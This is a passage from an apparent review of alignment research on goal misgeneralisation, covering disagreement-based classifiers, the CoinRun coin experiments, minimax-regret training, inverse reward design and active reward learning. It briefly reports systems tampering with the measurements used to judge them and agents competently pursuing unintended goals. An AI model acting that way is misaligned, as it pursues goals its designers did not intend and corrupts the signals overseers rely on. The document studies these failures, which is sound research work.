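| A | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42 | 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.12 |
| B | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12 | 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.32 |
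| C | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.28 | 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18 |
| Each of the other seven | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09 | 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 |

ACE selects picture A for (0, 1) and picture B for (1, 0). With natural logarithms, A contributes −log 0.6 − log 0.7 = 0.87 to the loss. Training reduces this by lowering p₁ and raising p₂. If p₁ falls to 0.3 and p₂ rises to 0.8, the probability of (0, 1) rises from 0.42 to 0.56 and A's contribution falls to 0.58. The other eight pictures contribute nothing, including C, on which both classifiers are unsure. ACE then selects again using the new outputs, so a different picture may replace A.

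D-BAT's rule would work very differently on these pictures. Its penalty for A is only 0.62, because the classifiers have a 54% chance of differing. The penalty is 1.71 for each of the seven pictures on which both classifiers confidently agree. The rule therefore penalizes most heavily the pictures most likely to be ordinary smiling faces with red bars.

The push towards confident answers also serves to move the boundary between classes away from places where many pictures lie close together. If smiling faces with blue bars form one cluster and frowning faces with red bars another, each classifier will tend to put a whole cluster on one side of its boundary. Without this push, it might settle on a mixture of colour and expression and cut through both clusters. Daniels and colleagues assume that human concepts also have their boundaries in the gaps between clusters, which is plausible for birds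 and trucks but much less so for concepts like honour.

They prove that when the correlation is complete, the correct pair of classifiers has the lowest possible loss as long as the bound for each kind of disagreement is no higher than its true rate. DivDis and D-BAT have this property only at one mix rate. The guarantee is fairly weak, because other pairs may have an equally low loss. Ordinary training also has this property, since the correct pair fits all the labels, but two copies of the colour classifier fit them too. The bound therefore has to be high enough to separate the classifiers without forcing them to disagree where the concepts agree.

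### HappyFaces

Aligned AI was already working on low mix rates in 2022, when it released HappyFaces, a set of face pictures. Its *Benchmark for successful concept extrapolation/avoiding goal misgeneralization* describes the task. Each picture shows a face, smiling or not, with either "HAPPY" or "SAD" printed across it. In the labelled pictures, the word is always "HAPPY" on smiling faces and "SAD" on the others. The unlabelled pictures include all four combinations of expression and word, and an algorithm has to produce one classifier for each of these two features.

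The test pictures contain equal numbers of each combination, so if both classifiers read the word, one scores 100% and the other 50%, for an average of 75%. Only an average above 75% shows that an algorithm has started to separate the features. The company's two targets were the lowest mix rate at which both classifiers were more than 90% accurate and the average performance at mix rates from 0 to 30%. Its own method reached 92.5% at a mix rate of 10% and averaged 0.903 over the range, where 1 would be perfect. DivDis tended to do best at mix rates near 50%.

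Readers questioned what the benchmark measured. One suggested sorting the unlabelled pictures into four clusters and using the labels to identify two of them, which would make the task mostly a clustering problem. Another asked what would stop a competitor from cropping each picture to show only the face or the word. Aligned AI answered that this would be cheating, because it would use the competitor's knowledge of the features. The first reader pointed out that a customer buying a safety system would want its engineers to use such knowledge. The company agreed, and said the benchmark was a toy version of a tool for engineers monitoring a system who have not anticipated how its features will separate.

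### The 2025 experiments

Daniels and colleagues compared ACE, DivDis, D-BAT and ordinary training on six datasets with complete correlations. Three were simple: points on a grid, digits joined to clothes, and digits joined to vehicles. The other three were more realistic. The first was the version of Waterbirds described above. The labelled photographs in the second showed only blond women and dark-haired men, so hair colour and gender were completely correlated. The third consisted of sentence pairs, and the labelled pairs contained words like "not" exactly when the two sentences contradicted each other.

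For each dataset, the researchers set the mix rate to 0.1, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1, and repeated every test with three random seeds. They ran ACE with a lower bound of 0.1 and again with a bound of 0.5. They measured average accuracy on both concepts and compared it with that of ordinary training.

With a bound of 0.1, ACE beat every other method at a mix rate of 0.1, but its accuracy fell as the mix rate rose. With a bound of 0.5, ACE did best at mix rates of 0.5 and above, and poorly at lower rates. DivDis had its best results at a mix rate of 0.5 and D-BAT at a mix rate of 1, as the theory predicts. D-BAT's typical accuracy was low at every mix rate, probably because neither concept was clearly simpler on some datasets. In those cases, its first classifier tends to learn a blend of the two concepts, so its second classifier has no single feature to avoid.

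A separate experiment used the original Waterbirds dataset, in which a few labelled birds are on the "wrong" background. The correlation between bird type and background is therefore strong but incomplete, so the data used in ordinary training contains some evidence that the background does not determine the label.

| Method | Worst-group accuracy on birds | Average accuracy on backgrounds |
|---|---|---|
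| ACE, bound 0.5 | 70.9% | 90.7% |
| DivDis | 67.7% | 72.9% |
| ACE, bound 0.1 | 53.9% | 74.0% |
| Ordinary training | 51.1% | 63.1% |
| D-BAT | 33.1% | 68.7% |

ACE's lead over DivDis on birds is small, given that the DivDis score varied by about eight points either way. ACE's lead on backgrounds is much clearer, so it separated the two concepts better. But the researchers used the test labels to work out which of the two classifiers had learned birds, so the table shows what a user could achieve by choosing correctly between them.

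The competing methods also scored higher in the papers that introduced them. Lee and colleagues reported a worst-group accuracy of at least 81% for DivDis on the same benchmark. Pagliardini and colleagues reported an average accuracy of 88.7% for D-BAT on Waterbirds, compared with 60.2% in the 2025 experiment. The difference may come partly from tuning. Daniels and colleagues tuned every method without labels from the new data, which is a fair test for a user who has none, but their procedure suits ACE's loss best. It gave D-BAT's disagreement term a weight of 0.15 on Waterbirds, whereas Pagliardini and colleagues had found that weights of 0.01 or less worked well. The 2025 results are good evidence that each method's performance depends on the mix rate, but weaker evidence for the size of ACE's lead.

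ACE also did well at detecting when a system had tampered with the measurements used to judge it, although a method designed for that purpose did better.

### Limits of learning by disagreement

Anyone using ACE has to guess the mix rate before knowing what the concepts are. If the concepts differ on 10 of 100 new faces but the bound is 0.5, ACE will try to produce 50 disagreements, at least 40 of them on faces where the expression and the bar match. Daniels and colleagues propose running ACE with many different bounds and choosing the highest one that doesn't noticeably increase the loss on unlabelled pictures held back from training. This gave a very strong signal on the artificial image sets and a moderate one on the realistic ones. But they chose the cut-off for a noticeable increase after seeing the true mix rates and test results, so the cut-off might not work on a new problem.

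A correct bound does not guarantee useful concepts, because classifiers can disagree about features that nobody cares about. For example, a classifier could separate some of the new faces by their lighting and still fit every label. Benoit and colleagues prove that disagreement alone does not prevent this. If there are two new faces, both smiling, three classifiers could answer "frowning, frowning", "frowning, smiling" and "smiling, frowning". Any two of them agree on at most one face, so they are a varied group, but none of them gets more than one face right. With n new faces, there can be 2n − 1 such classifiers, none of which does better than guessing.

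In practice, these methods rely on the network's inductive bias to make the second or third simplest rule a sensible one, so they are sensitive to the choice of network. Benoit and colleagues found that using the second-best network for a dataset instead of the best could lower the score by up to 20 percentage points. In one experiment with D-BAT, they changed only the unlabelled pictures. With one set, a simple network scored 89.2% and a more elaborate image network 56.7%. With the other, the simple network scored 55.4% and the image network 77.0%. Using more than two classifiers did not meaningfully improve results.

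When the methods find the right candidates, a person may be able to tell them apart quickly. In *Concept extrapolation for hypothesis generation*, Leask, Armstrong and Gorman recreated an old and probably untrue story about a military program that learned to detect the weather instead of tanks. They trained a network on pictures of tanks on bright days and empty forests on dark ones, and it learned to judge brightness. Their algorithm then produced a second classifier, and the two pictures on which the classifiers disagreed most were enough to show that the second one was detecting tanks.

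That choice was easy because everyone knew that the label was supposed to mean "tank". The labels in HappyFaces could be meant to train a program that recognises emotions or one that reads text. Given a sad face with "HAPPY" written on it, the first program should answer "sad" and the second "happy". No number of unlabelled faces will show which program the trainer wanted.

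## The CoinRun experiment with two candidate goals

An agent that has learned the wrong feature acts on it, sometimes very competently, whereas a classifier mislabels pictures. The standard demonstration uses CoinRun, a video game OpenAI researchers created in 2018. The player starts at the left of a level and has to get past lava and monsters. The only reward is for touching a coin, which also ends the level. A program keeps generating new levels, so an agent can't succeed by memorising a route.

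In the original game, the coin is always at the right-hand end of the level, so "get the coin" and "go right" earn the same reward in every training level. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained agents on such levels and then tested them with the coin in random places. The agents still dodged the monsters, but they generally ignored the coin and carried on to the end of the level.

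### Lack of skill and the wrong goal

An agent can also fail in a new environment because its skills stop working. In their slides, Langosco and colleagues give the example of an agent that plays badly when the contrast of the picture changes. In goal misgeneralisation, the agent keeps its skills but pursues an unintended goal. Langosco and colleagues consider this potentially more dangerous, because a capable agent can bring about arbitrarily bad situations, while a clumsy one causes only accidents.

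Their formal definition compares two explanations of a trajectory τ, the record of where the agent went and what it did:

p_agent(τ) = Σ p(τ | R) × P(R)

p_device(τ) = Σ p(τ | d) × P(d)

The first sum runs over possible reward functions R, and p(τ | R) is the probability that an agent pursuing R would produce the trajectory τ. The second sum runs over "devices" d, which are policies that need not have a goal. P(R) and P(d) are prior probabilities. A policy shows goal misgeneralisation if it earns a low reward in the new environment and p_agent is, on average, higher than p_device.

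Langosco and colleagues calculated both quantities for a small grid in which each possible goal was to reach a particular square. One policy always walked to the square where the goal had been in training, and the formula gave a probability of 0.9999 that it was goal-directed. Another policy had memorised a single route and moved at random everywhere else, and its probability of being goal-directed was 0.067.

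The definition is hard to apply to anything much larger. Langosco and colleagues acknowledge that useful priors are hard to choose and that the calculation soon becomes intractable. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, add that the definition doesn't specify what counts as a low reward. They propose comparing an agent's results with what would have happened if nobody had deployed it. By that standard, an agent that misses the coin does no harm, because the reward would also have been zero without the agent. So although CoinRun can show that an agent has the wrong goal, it can't show how much damage such a goal can do.

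### More than two possible goals

Besides "go right", the agent could have learned another wrong goal that fits the training levels, which is to head for the wall that was always next to the coin. Langosco and colleagues tested this possibility by letting the agent pass through the wall. It kept going right in all 114 cases in which it reached the wall.

The agent had an actor that chose the moves and a critic that estimated the reward still to come. The critic's estimate was highest just before the wall, and a visible coin made no discernible difference to it in a test with 950 images. Neither part had learned to value the coin. The actor had learned to go right, and the critic had learned to value the wall.

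Anyone who knew about the failure could easily prevent it. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels, the agents ignored it far less often. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) replicated the failure and found that agents trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost fifth of the level could find them anywhere. A similar failure in mazes was harder to prevent. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find cheese in the top right corner, and it kept using the location as a guide until they spread the cheese over quite a large region.

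### Aligned AI's experiment

Moving some of the coins in training works only if someone thinks to do it and the agent receives the correct reward when it finds them. Aligned AI attempted a harder task, in which the agent could look at levels with moved coins but received no reward there. In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) first produced the standard agent through ordinary training, for 200 million steps on 100,000 levels with the coin at the right-hand end.

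The ACE agent then explored 50 new levels with the coin in random places. It moved mainly to the right and saved the images from the first 50 steps. Each example combined the last two images with a grey bar that encoded the agent's latest action. The two images together showed how the player was moving. ACE compared these unlabelled examples with the rewarded and unrewarded situations from training, and looked for different reward functions that fitted the training data equally well.

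The method produced two candidate rewards, one for reaching the right-hand end and the other for reaching the coin. A "prudent" agent could maximise the average of the two without human help. Alternatively, the system could show a person two images, each scoring highly on one of the candidates, and ask which showed success. The person picked the image that matched the coin reward, and the agent trained for another 100,000 steps in the new levels, using its own estimate of that reward.

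The researchers tested the agents on 50,000 other levels with randomly placed coins. They also tested an untrained baseline that chose at random between moving right, jumping right, and moving down and to the right.

| Agent | Coins collected | Percentage points above baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline that always moves right | 55.50% | 0 |
| Standard agent | 59.13% | 3.63 |
| Prudent ACE agent (averages both candidates) | 65.42% | 9.92 |
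| ACE agent with the human choice | 71.70% | 16.20 |

### Why the baseline matters

A program that ignores the coin still collects it 55.50% of the time, because the coin is often on the way. The standard agent's 59.13% is only slightly higher, so it doesn't show that the agent went for the coin in more than half of the levels. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that its small lead came from avoiding monsters and lava and getting stuck less often. In one level, the standard agent jumped up and down against the right-hand wall with the coin in plain view behind it, while the ACE agent went back for the coin.

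The claim that ACE improved performance more than fourfold compares the two agents' leads over the baseline: ACE's 16.20 is about 4.5 times the standard agent's 3.63. ACE collected about 21% more coins. The larger figure better reflects how much more the agent sought the coin, but it depends heavily on the choice of baseline. If the baseline had been a more skilful program that ignored the coin, the standard agent's lead might have shrunk to almost nothing, making the ratio far larger.

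Langosco and colleagues used a different baseline: how often an agent would hit the coin by accident if the coin were invisible. Their agents missed the coin slightly less often than an agent that couldn't see it would, even when the coin had always been at the end of the level in training. They also counted failures differently, so the two sets of scores are not comparable. Armstrong and colleagues say that one of the earlier researchers confirmed the difference in baselines and considered their scoring reasonable.

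### Did ACE solve the problem?

The paper's subtitle is "Solving Goal Misgeneralisation", though its conclusion calls success in one test environment "a good start". Kahn reported the result as a claimed breakthrough in AI safety that still had to hold up in real-world testing. Armstrong told Kahn he had seen good progress with half of the 50 examples, and that the company was aiming for an agent that would find the right goal the first time it met an unfamiliar situation.

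The best score depended on a person choosing between the images. The paper says that the agent received no new reward information in the new levels, but this choice told it which reward was correct. The choice took a moment and supplied only one bit of information, but it settled the question that the training data had left open. Armstrong and colleagues say that the agent will eventually be able to make this choice itself, and leave that to later papers. Kahn's article describes ACE as already testing the candidates against the new data, but the 71.70% score was not obtained that way.

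The prudent agent is better evidence for what ACE can do alone, because it had no human help and still scored nearly ten points higher than the baseline. It may have done worse than the other ACE agent because touching the coin ends the level. To collect both rewards, it would have to go to the right-hand end first and then come back, passing more monsters.

One bit was enough because ACE had already found the right candidate. If its two reward functions had been "go right" and "reach the wall", which also fit the training levels, the person would have had no good image to choose. Finding the coin was the most impressive part of the result, but other researchers could not check how ACE did it, because the paper described the algorithm as proprietary and did not give its loss function. Daniels and colleagues published a version for classifiers two years later.

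The score also doesn't separate lack of skill from pursuit of the wrong goal. The best agent missed 28.30% of the coins, but the percentage doesn't show whether it died on the way, got stuck or ran past them. Langosco and colleagues had counted these failures separately. Armstrong and colleagues also did not include an agent trained with the true reward on randomly placed coins, which would have shown how high a score was possible.

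In one level, it is hard to tell whether the standard agent fails because it lacks skill or because it has the wrong goal. The coin is on a ledge with monsters beyond it. The standard agent stays at the left, apparently because it can't get past the monsters, while the ACE agent jumps straight to the coin and finishes the level before the monsters reach it. Someone watching only the standard agent would probably blame its lack of skill, but an equally skilful agent with the right goal wouldn't have needed to pass the monsters.

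The paper's formal definition doesn't separate the two either. Under this definition, an agent misgeneralises if it behaves as though it were maximising some reward R′ in both environments, but the true reward only in training. Armstrong had helped to show that a reward function can reward an agent for doing whatever it does. With that choice of R′, an agent that blunders about because the contrast has changed would also qualify. The definition by Langosco and colleagues avoids this by comparing goals with devices as explanations of the behaviour.

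Chance differences between test levels can't explain the results, since with 50,000 levels they would amount to only about 0.2 percentage points. The paper gives a single score for each agent, so we don't know how much the scores would vary if the researchers repeated the training. The experiment also covered only one game, with one feature moved. Armstrong and colleagues expect ACE to work on many similar problems because it doesn't depend on a particular kind of model, but this experiment didn't test that.

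### What the agent had learned about the coin

The moved coin is still a standard example, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) uses it to explain goal misgeneralisation. Researchers have also looked more closely at why the agent ignores the coin.

Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, let a standard CoinRun agent ask for its next move from an expert agent that had been trained with coins in random places. The standard agent collected more coins when it asked for help whenever it was unsure which action to take than when it played alone. But it mostly asked after reaching the right-hand wall, when it had already passed the coin. Asking at random moments worked significantly better than asking when unsure.

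To find out how much better the timing could be, Trinh and colleagues trained two programs on the test levels to decide when to call the expert. The first received the game's images, and called the expert 11.4% of the time when the coin was visible and never when it was not. The second received only the standard agent's internal representation of the images. It called the expert 6.1% of the time when the coin was visible and 13.4% when it was not, and seemed to be responding to ledges. Trinh and colleagues suggest that the agent's representation did not include the coin.

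If so, no method that relies only on that representation could discover that the coin was the goal. ACE worked from the images, which still showed the coin. Any system that discards features that did not affect its reward in training would have the same limitation, since those features may matter later.

It is also hard to predict which feature an agent will keep. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find a yellow line in a maze, then offered it a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time, so it had learned colour rather than shape. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained agents on objects such as red crosses and black rings, and found that shape usually mattered more than colour. The agents' choices between unfamiliar pairs of objects were fairly consistent. Scores fitted to some pairs correctly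 predicted the preferred object in 89.73% of the others. When an agent was then trained on a different object, it often still valued features of the first, so its final goal depended on the order of its training.

### Training on the levels that expose the mistake

If only a few training levels have a moved coin, an agent can ignore them and still earn nearly all the available reward. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) tried to make such levels have more influence on training. They call a level "distinguishing" if an agent can pursue the wrong goal perfectly there and still do badly on the right one.

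Suppose rewards range from 0 to 1, and 1% of the training levels are distinguishing. An agent that always pursues the wrong goal loses at most 0.01 on average. If training stops once the agent's average reward is within 0.01 of the best possible, it may stop while the agent is still pursuing the wrong goal. If the agent later encounters mainly distinguishing levels, it could lose almost all of the available reward.

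Minimax-regret training adds an adversary that looks for levels with high regret, where the agent earns much less reward than it could have. The agent trains on these levels and learns to reduce its regret. If the agent ignores the coin, the adversary will choose levels where the coin is away from its usual place until the agent learns to collect it.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that this works if the training is good enough. An agent that can see the whole level could in principle act optimally in every level, so the lowest achievable maximum regret is zero. If training gets within 0.01 of that, the agent's average regret is at most 0.01 on any selection of levels, including the one it meets after training. The guarantee covers only levels that the adversary could have chosen.

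An adversary that looked for low rewards instead of high regret would not work. In the researchers' test, walls blocked every route to the goal in typically about 80% of the mazes such an adversary collected. No agent could do better in these mazes, so their regret is zero and an adversary that seeks high regret gains nothing by choosing them.

The experiments used three maze games instead of CoinRun. In the first, a mouse looks for cheese that is usually in the top left corner. In the second, the cheese is usually on a dish. In the third, the mouse collects keys to open chests and earns a reward only for opening chests. The training levels usually had few keys and many chests, while the test levels had many keys and few chests. The researchers varied the share of levels that distinguished the candidate goals from one in 100,000 to one in ten. They trained each agent for 200 million steps,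 or 400 million in the game with keys.

Ordinary training on randomly drawn levels needed about 10% of levels to be distinguishing in the corner and key games, and about 1% in the dish game. In the corner game, every regret-based method succeeded with 1%. The most flexible adversary, which could also edit levels, succeeded in all three games with as few as one distinguishing level in 100,000 if it could calculate regret exactly. In the dish game, even 1,500 million steps of ordinary training did less to prevent the failure than 200 million steps of most regret-based methods.

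Exact regret is rarely available, because it requires knowing the best possible score for each level. In place of that score, the adversary used the best score the agent had achieved so far. In the game with keys, this estimate was so misleading that the editing method did worse than ordinary training. The adversaries also failed when there were no distinguishing levels, unless their edits could create some. The researchers partly designed the dish game to produce the failure, encoding the dish's position six times and the cheese's only once. When they encoded both once, even ordinary training was fairly robust.

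Minimax regret still requires knowing the right goal. Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume that the reward is correct in the distinguishing levels, whereas Aligned AI's agent received no reward there. This assumption is easy to satisfy when the goal is to reach some cheese, but they acknowledge that real reward functions may be wrong in these unusual cases. For example, if the reward for lowering carbon dioxide depends on detector readings, an agent that leaves the detectors alone will have high regret wherever it could have tampered with them. The adversary would choose those situations repeatedly, and training would teach the agent to tamper.

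## Acting and asking while several reward functions remain possible

In the CoinRun experiment, a person settled which reward was correct by choosing between two images. Agents will often have to act before anyone has made such a choice, and sometimes before anyone has noticed that one is needed.

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of Alice, an engineer programming a robot to reach a target. She expects it to encounter only grass and dirt, so she writes a reward function that favours quick routes and penalises crossing grass. The robot later comes across lava, which Alice never thought of. If it takes her reward function literally, it may drive straight into the lava.

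The robot could instead treat the reward function as evidence about what Alice wants. If there was no lava where she tested it, a reward function with a huge penalty for lava would have produced the same behaviour as the one she wrote, so her choice is not evidence that lava is harmless. People interpret sentences similarly. If someone says that some of the apples are red, we usually infer that the others are not, because a speaker who meant all of them would have said so.

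### Treating a written reward as evidence

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that designers tend to write reward functions that lead to good behaviour in the environment they have in mind. Let w be the weights Alice wrote for the features and w* the weights she intended. Then

P(w | w*) ∝ exp(β w*·φ(w))

Here φ(w) is the average total of each feature, such as steps on grass, along the routes that the robot would take in the training environment if it optimised w. The product w*·φ(w) is how good those routes are by Alice's real standards, and β is how reliably she picks a good reward function. Bayes' rule turns this into a probability for each possible intention:

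P(w* | w) ∝ P(w*) × exp(β w*·φ(w)) / Z(w*)

Z(w*) adds up the same exponential for every reward function that Alice could have written.

No route in training crosses lava, so the lava total in φ is zero whatever reward function Alice writes. The weight of lava in w* therefore has no effect on the exponential or on Z, and the robot's beliefs about lava don't change. Its beliefs about grass do change, because if Alice had liked grass, she would probably not have written a reward function that made the robot avoid it.

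Z takes a lot of computation because the robot has to plan a route for every reward function that Alice might have written. One shortcut is to use a random sample of these functions. Another is to apply inverse reinforcement learning as if the robot had watched β demonstrations of the behaviour that Alice's reward function produces in training.

The researchers tested the method on small grids by counting how often the robot entered lava. The training map was 70% dirt and 30% grass, while the test map was 5% lava, 66.5% dirt and 28.5% grass. In the simplest version, the robot had a feature for lava that had never been active in training. In another, it had two sensors that always agreed in training, but on the test map lava looked like grass to one and like the target to the other. A robot that took the reward literally might head for the lava, but the robot using inverse reward design went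 to the target that both sensors recognised.

The hardest versions had no feature for lava, only 50 raw measurements of each cell. The robot still largely avoided lava when the reward depended directly on those measurements. It did worse when a classifier first sorted every cell into dirt, grass or target. This made the robot's inference harder, because the behaviour it reasoned from was planned on the classifier's output instead of the raw measurements. A robot that took the reward literally also did worse with the classifier, which could mistake lava for the target.

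### The average and the worst case

A robot that is uncertain about lava may still not avoid it. Suppose a short route crosses three lava cells, and a detour around them carries a penalty of 4. Lava's reward per cell is equally likely to be −10, 0 or +10, and the reward for arriving is the same on both routes.

| Value of a lava cell | Short route | Detour |
|---|---|---|
| −10 | −30 | −4 |
| 0 | 0 | −4 |
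| +10 | +30 | −4 |
| Average | 0 | −4 |
| Worst case | −30 | −4 |

A robot that maximises the average reward takes the short route, and would do so even if lava might be worth −1,000 or +1,000, because the average would still be zero. Maximising the average over several reward functions is the same as maximising a single reward function, their mean, so the robot acts as if lava were certain to be harmless. A robot that maximises the worst case takes the detour, giving up 4 in reward to avoid a possible loss of 30.

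Averaging the candidate reward functions worked reasonably well for the prudent CoinRun agent because the agent could often collect both rewards. Averaging works badly when the candidates conflict and the result would be disastrous under one of them.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore used the worst case over a sample of candidate reward functions. They could apply it to the route as a whole or to each cell separately. Suppose a route crosses one cell of lava and one of ice. One candidate values lava at −10 and ice at +10, and the other reverses these. The whole route scores 0 under both candidates, but taking the worst case cell by cell gives −20. The cell-by-cell method was much more reliable in their tests. They suggest this is because it only needs each kind of terrain to get a low reward from at least one sampled candidate, whereas the whole-route method needs a single candidate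 that gives low rewards to all of them.

The worst case also depends on where each candidate's zero is set. Adding a constant to every route's score under one candidate doesn't change which route scores highest under it, so we can't learn the constant from Alice's choices. But the constant can change the robot's decision. If we score each route by how much better it is than the detour, the detour scores 0 under every candidate and the short route scores −26, +4 or +34, so the detour has the better worst case. If we instead measure from the short route, that route scores 0 and the detour scores +26, −4 or −34. Now the short route has the better worst case, although Alice's possible preferences are the same. Whichever route we use as the zero wins, unless the other is better under every candidate. The choice of zero doesn't affect a comparison of averages, where the short route is ahead by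 4 either way.

Someone therefore has to choose a common reference point. If the starting position always counts as zero, the robot tends to stay there when it is very uncertain. If the reference is the average mix of features in training, the robot falls back on behaviour that resembles its training. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also tried adjusting each candidate for how much reward was available across all routes. The training average worked best. They attribute this to the similarity of the two maps, which usually let the robot find a familiar sort of route around the lava. They expect the right choice to depend on the situation.

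### When to become cautious

Armstrong proposes that an agent should become cautious when its reward function splinters, and very cautious when it splinters a lot. The agent acts normally as long as there is one natural way to extend the reward, but acts conservatively or asks a person if there are several and they conflict. He considers this almost the same as inverse reward design, with the difference in emphasis that he starts from a known reward function whose features have become uncertain rather than from an unknown one. The sorting machine would have a reason to ask for help when it discovered palladium, even though the objects in front of it looked ordinary. One reader compared this to wanting a human assistant to ask for help when they felt torn about what to do.

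Armstrong argues that other cautious designs lack a good measure of when to be cautious. A quantilizer, for example, ranks the available plans and picks at random from the top fraction q instead of taking the best. Suppose there are 1,000 plans and the top five exploit a flaw in the reward function. With q at 1%, the agent has a 50% chance of picking one of those five. With q at 10%, the chance falls to 5%, but the agent is also more likely to pick a mediocre plan. To set q correctly, the designer would need to know where the flawed plans are in the ranking.

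In *"How conservative" should the partial maximisers be?*, Armstrong points out that a setting that is safe in one possible world may be disastrous in another. Pessimistic agents, which plan for bad outcomes, have a similar parameter that is even harder to interpret. He asks what such an agent should do if it finds an unexpected red button connected to nuclear weapons, since pressing it could either start a launch or cancel one.

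If the agent detected splintering, it would learn only that its goal did not determine which kind of button it had found. That would be a good reason to ask. Detection will also be imperfect. One commenter warned that measures of uncertainty can prevent many kinds of failure but will never catch every bad situation in advance. Armstrong replied that he thinks of detection as a matter of degree.

*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) describes a newer pessimistic agent that becomes cautious in unfamiliar situations. Its actual rewards are always between 0 and 1, but it believes a reward of −L is possible. After many high rewards, it becomes confident about familiar actions but can't rule out −L for unfamiliar ones. If L is 1,000, a new scheme with a 99% chance of a reward of 1 and a 1% chance of −1,000 has an expected reward of −9.01, so the agent chooses a familiar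 action instead. If even its best option has a predicted value of −1 or less, it hands control to a trusted mentor.

Ebtekar and Cohen prove that the agent learns to do about as well as its best mentor while handing over control less and less often. They also prove that it will not, by its own choice, cause certain simple kinds of event before a mentor has. The proofs assume that the true environment is among the agent's models, and the agent is a variant of AIXI, which no real computer could run. Someone still has to choose L and the threshold, so part of Armstrong's complaint applies here.

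*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim et al., 2025) proves a related result for environments where some mistakes are permanent. Most learning algorithms with guarantees rely on trying everything, which is unsafe in such environments. The paper's agent instead asks a mentor for help and applies what it learns to similar states. Its total lost reward and its number of questions both grow more slowly than time, so it gradually becomes self-sufficient. Value splintering threatens this method because two situations can be similar in every respect the agent compares but differ in one that matters to people.

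### What a question is worth

In the lava example, the robot could ask Alice which route she prefers. She will choose the detour if lava is worth −10 and the short route otherwise. The robot's expected reward is then (−4 + 0 + 30)/3, or about 8.67, compared with 0 if it takes the short route without asking. The question is worth asking if the time and trouble it takes reduce the reward by less than 8.67.

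Armstrong's measure of splintering, extended to three candidates, gives the same result. The robot could get at most −4, 0 and 30 under the three candidates, an average of 8.67, while the best it can do for all three at once is 0. The difference is the reward lost to ambiguity, which equals the value of an answer that resolves it, so an agent could use the measure to decide when a question is worth the trouble.

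Active reward learning is the name for methods that choose questions in this way. Most of them choose the question with the greatest expected information gain, which is

H(answer) − average of H(answer | candidate)

H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. The first term is large when the agent can't predict the answer. Subtracting the second lowers the value of questions whose answers would be unpredictable even if the agent knew what the person wanted, for example because the person finds the options hard to compare. Alice chooses the detour with probability 1/3, so if she answers reliably, the question provides 0.92 bits. A question about grass and dirt would provide almost none.

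However, information gain does not measure how much reward is at stake. If the robot asked only whether lava is better than dirt, which is worth 0, the answer would be "yes" with probability 1/3 and would also provide 0.92 bits. But after a "no", lava could still be worth −10, so the robot would take the detour. Its expected reward would be (30 − 4 − 4)/3, or about 7.33, compared with 8.67 for the question about routes.

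*Active Inverse Reward Design* (Mindermann, Shah and colleagues, 2018) applies information gain to writing a reward function. In its example, Alice wants an agent to buy plane tickets. She would pay $5 to avoid a stop and $3 to avoid an overnight flight. Her first reward function counts only the price, and the agent picks a $6 flight with a stop. She adds a penalty for stops, and the agent correctly picks a $7 non-stop flight. Alice makes no further changes, and the agent later buys an overnight flight because she never included overnight flights in the reward function.

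Inverse reward design would not help much with this mistake, since the agent would learn only that the $7 flight was the best. Mindermann and colleagues have Alice choose between two reward functions, one that selects the $6 overnight flight and one that selects an $8 daytime flight, though she doesn't really want either flight. When Alice chooses the second, the agent learns that avoiding an overnight flight matters more to her than saving $2.

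In the simulations, even randomly chosen questions of this sort gave better results than inverse reward design after as few as five answers. Choosing the questions by information gain improved the results substantially further. A program with access to the true reward function supplied all the answers.

### An experiment with robot arms

*Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) reports an experiment that used people's own teaching to decide what to ask them. It considers a person who shows a robot how to carry coffee past a laptop. The person keeps the cup upright and away from the laptop but pays little attention to how close the cup comes to someone else in the room. Standard active learning starts with everything the demonstrations seem to show, including the false impression that this distance doesn't matter. It then has to use its first few questions to correct that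 impression.

Merker and colleagues sort the features into three groups. The robot keeps what it learned about features that the demonstrations taught well. For neglected features, it discards what it learned and treats all weights as equally plausible. Features that a language model classifies as irrelevant, such as the distance to an apple, get a weight close to zero. Most of the remaining uncertainty is then about the neglected features, so the question with the greatest information gain is usually about them.

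In simulation, the researchers scored each method by the true reward of the 20 movements it ranked highest. The new method beat the standard one by 13.0% after five questions and by 11.3% after ten, averaged over 20 combinations of scene and neglected features. The largest gain was 30.8%, after four questions, when the demonstrations for carrying a utensil had neglected both the distance to a person and whether the utensil pointed at them.

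The researchers also tested the method with 12 people, who answered ten questions for each task. In some conditions, the robot told them which feature it was unsure about. Both the corrected starting beliefs and the explanations significantly improved the learned reward, and each helped more when combined with the other. But the researchers gave the robot the correct list of neglected features, so the test shows only that the method works once those features are known.

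A drawback of asking people to concentrate on one feature is that their answers don't show how to balance it against the others. In simulations with a single neglected feature, performance with explanations rose at first and then declined. One participant was not sure how much weight to give the feature the robot had mentioned.

The robot arms had only a few relevant features. To estimate information gain, an agent needs to represent all the reward functions that remain possible, which is hard for larger reward models. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) presents a way to do this by sampling the parameters of neural networks. But no method of choosing questions helps if the people answering are unsure what they want.

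### When the intended reward is not a candidate

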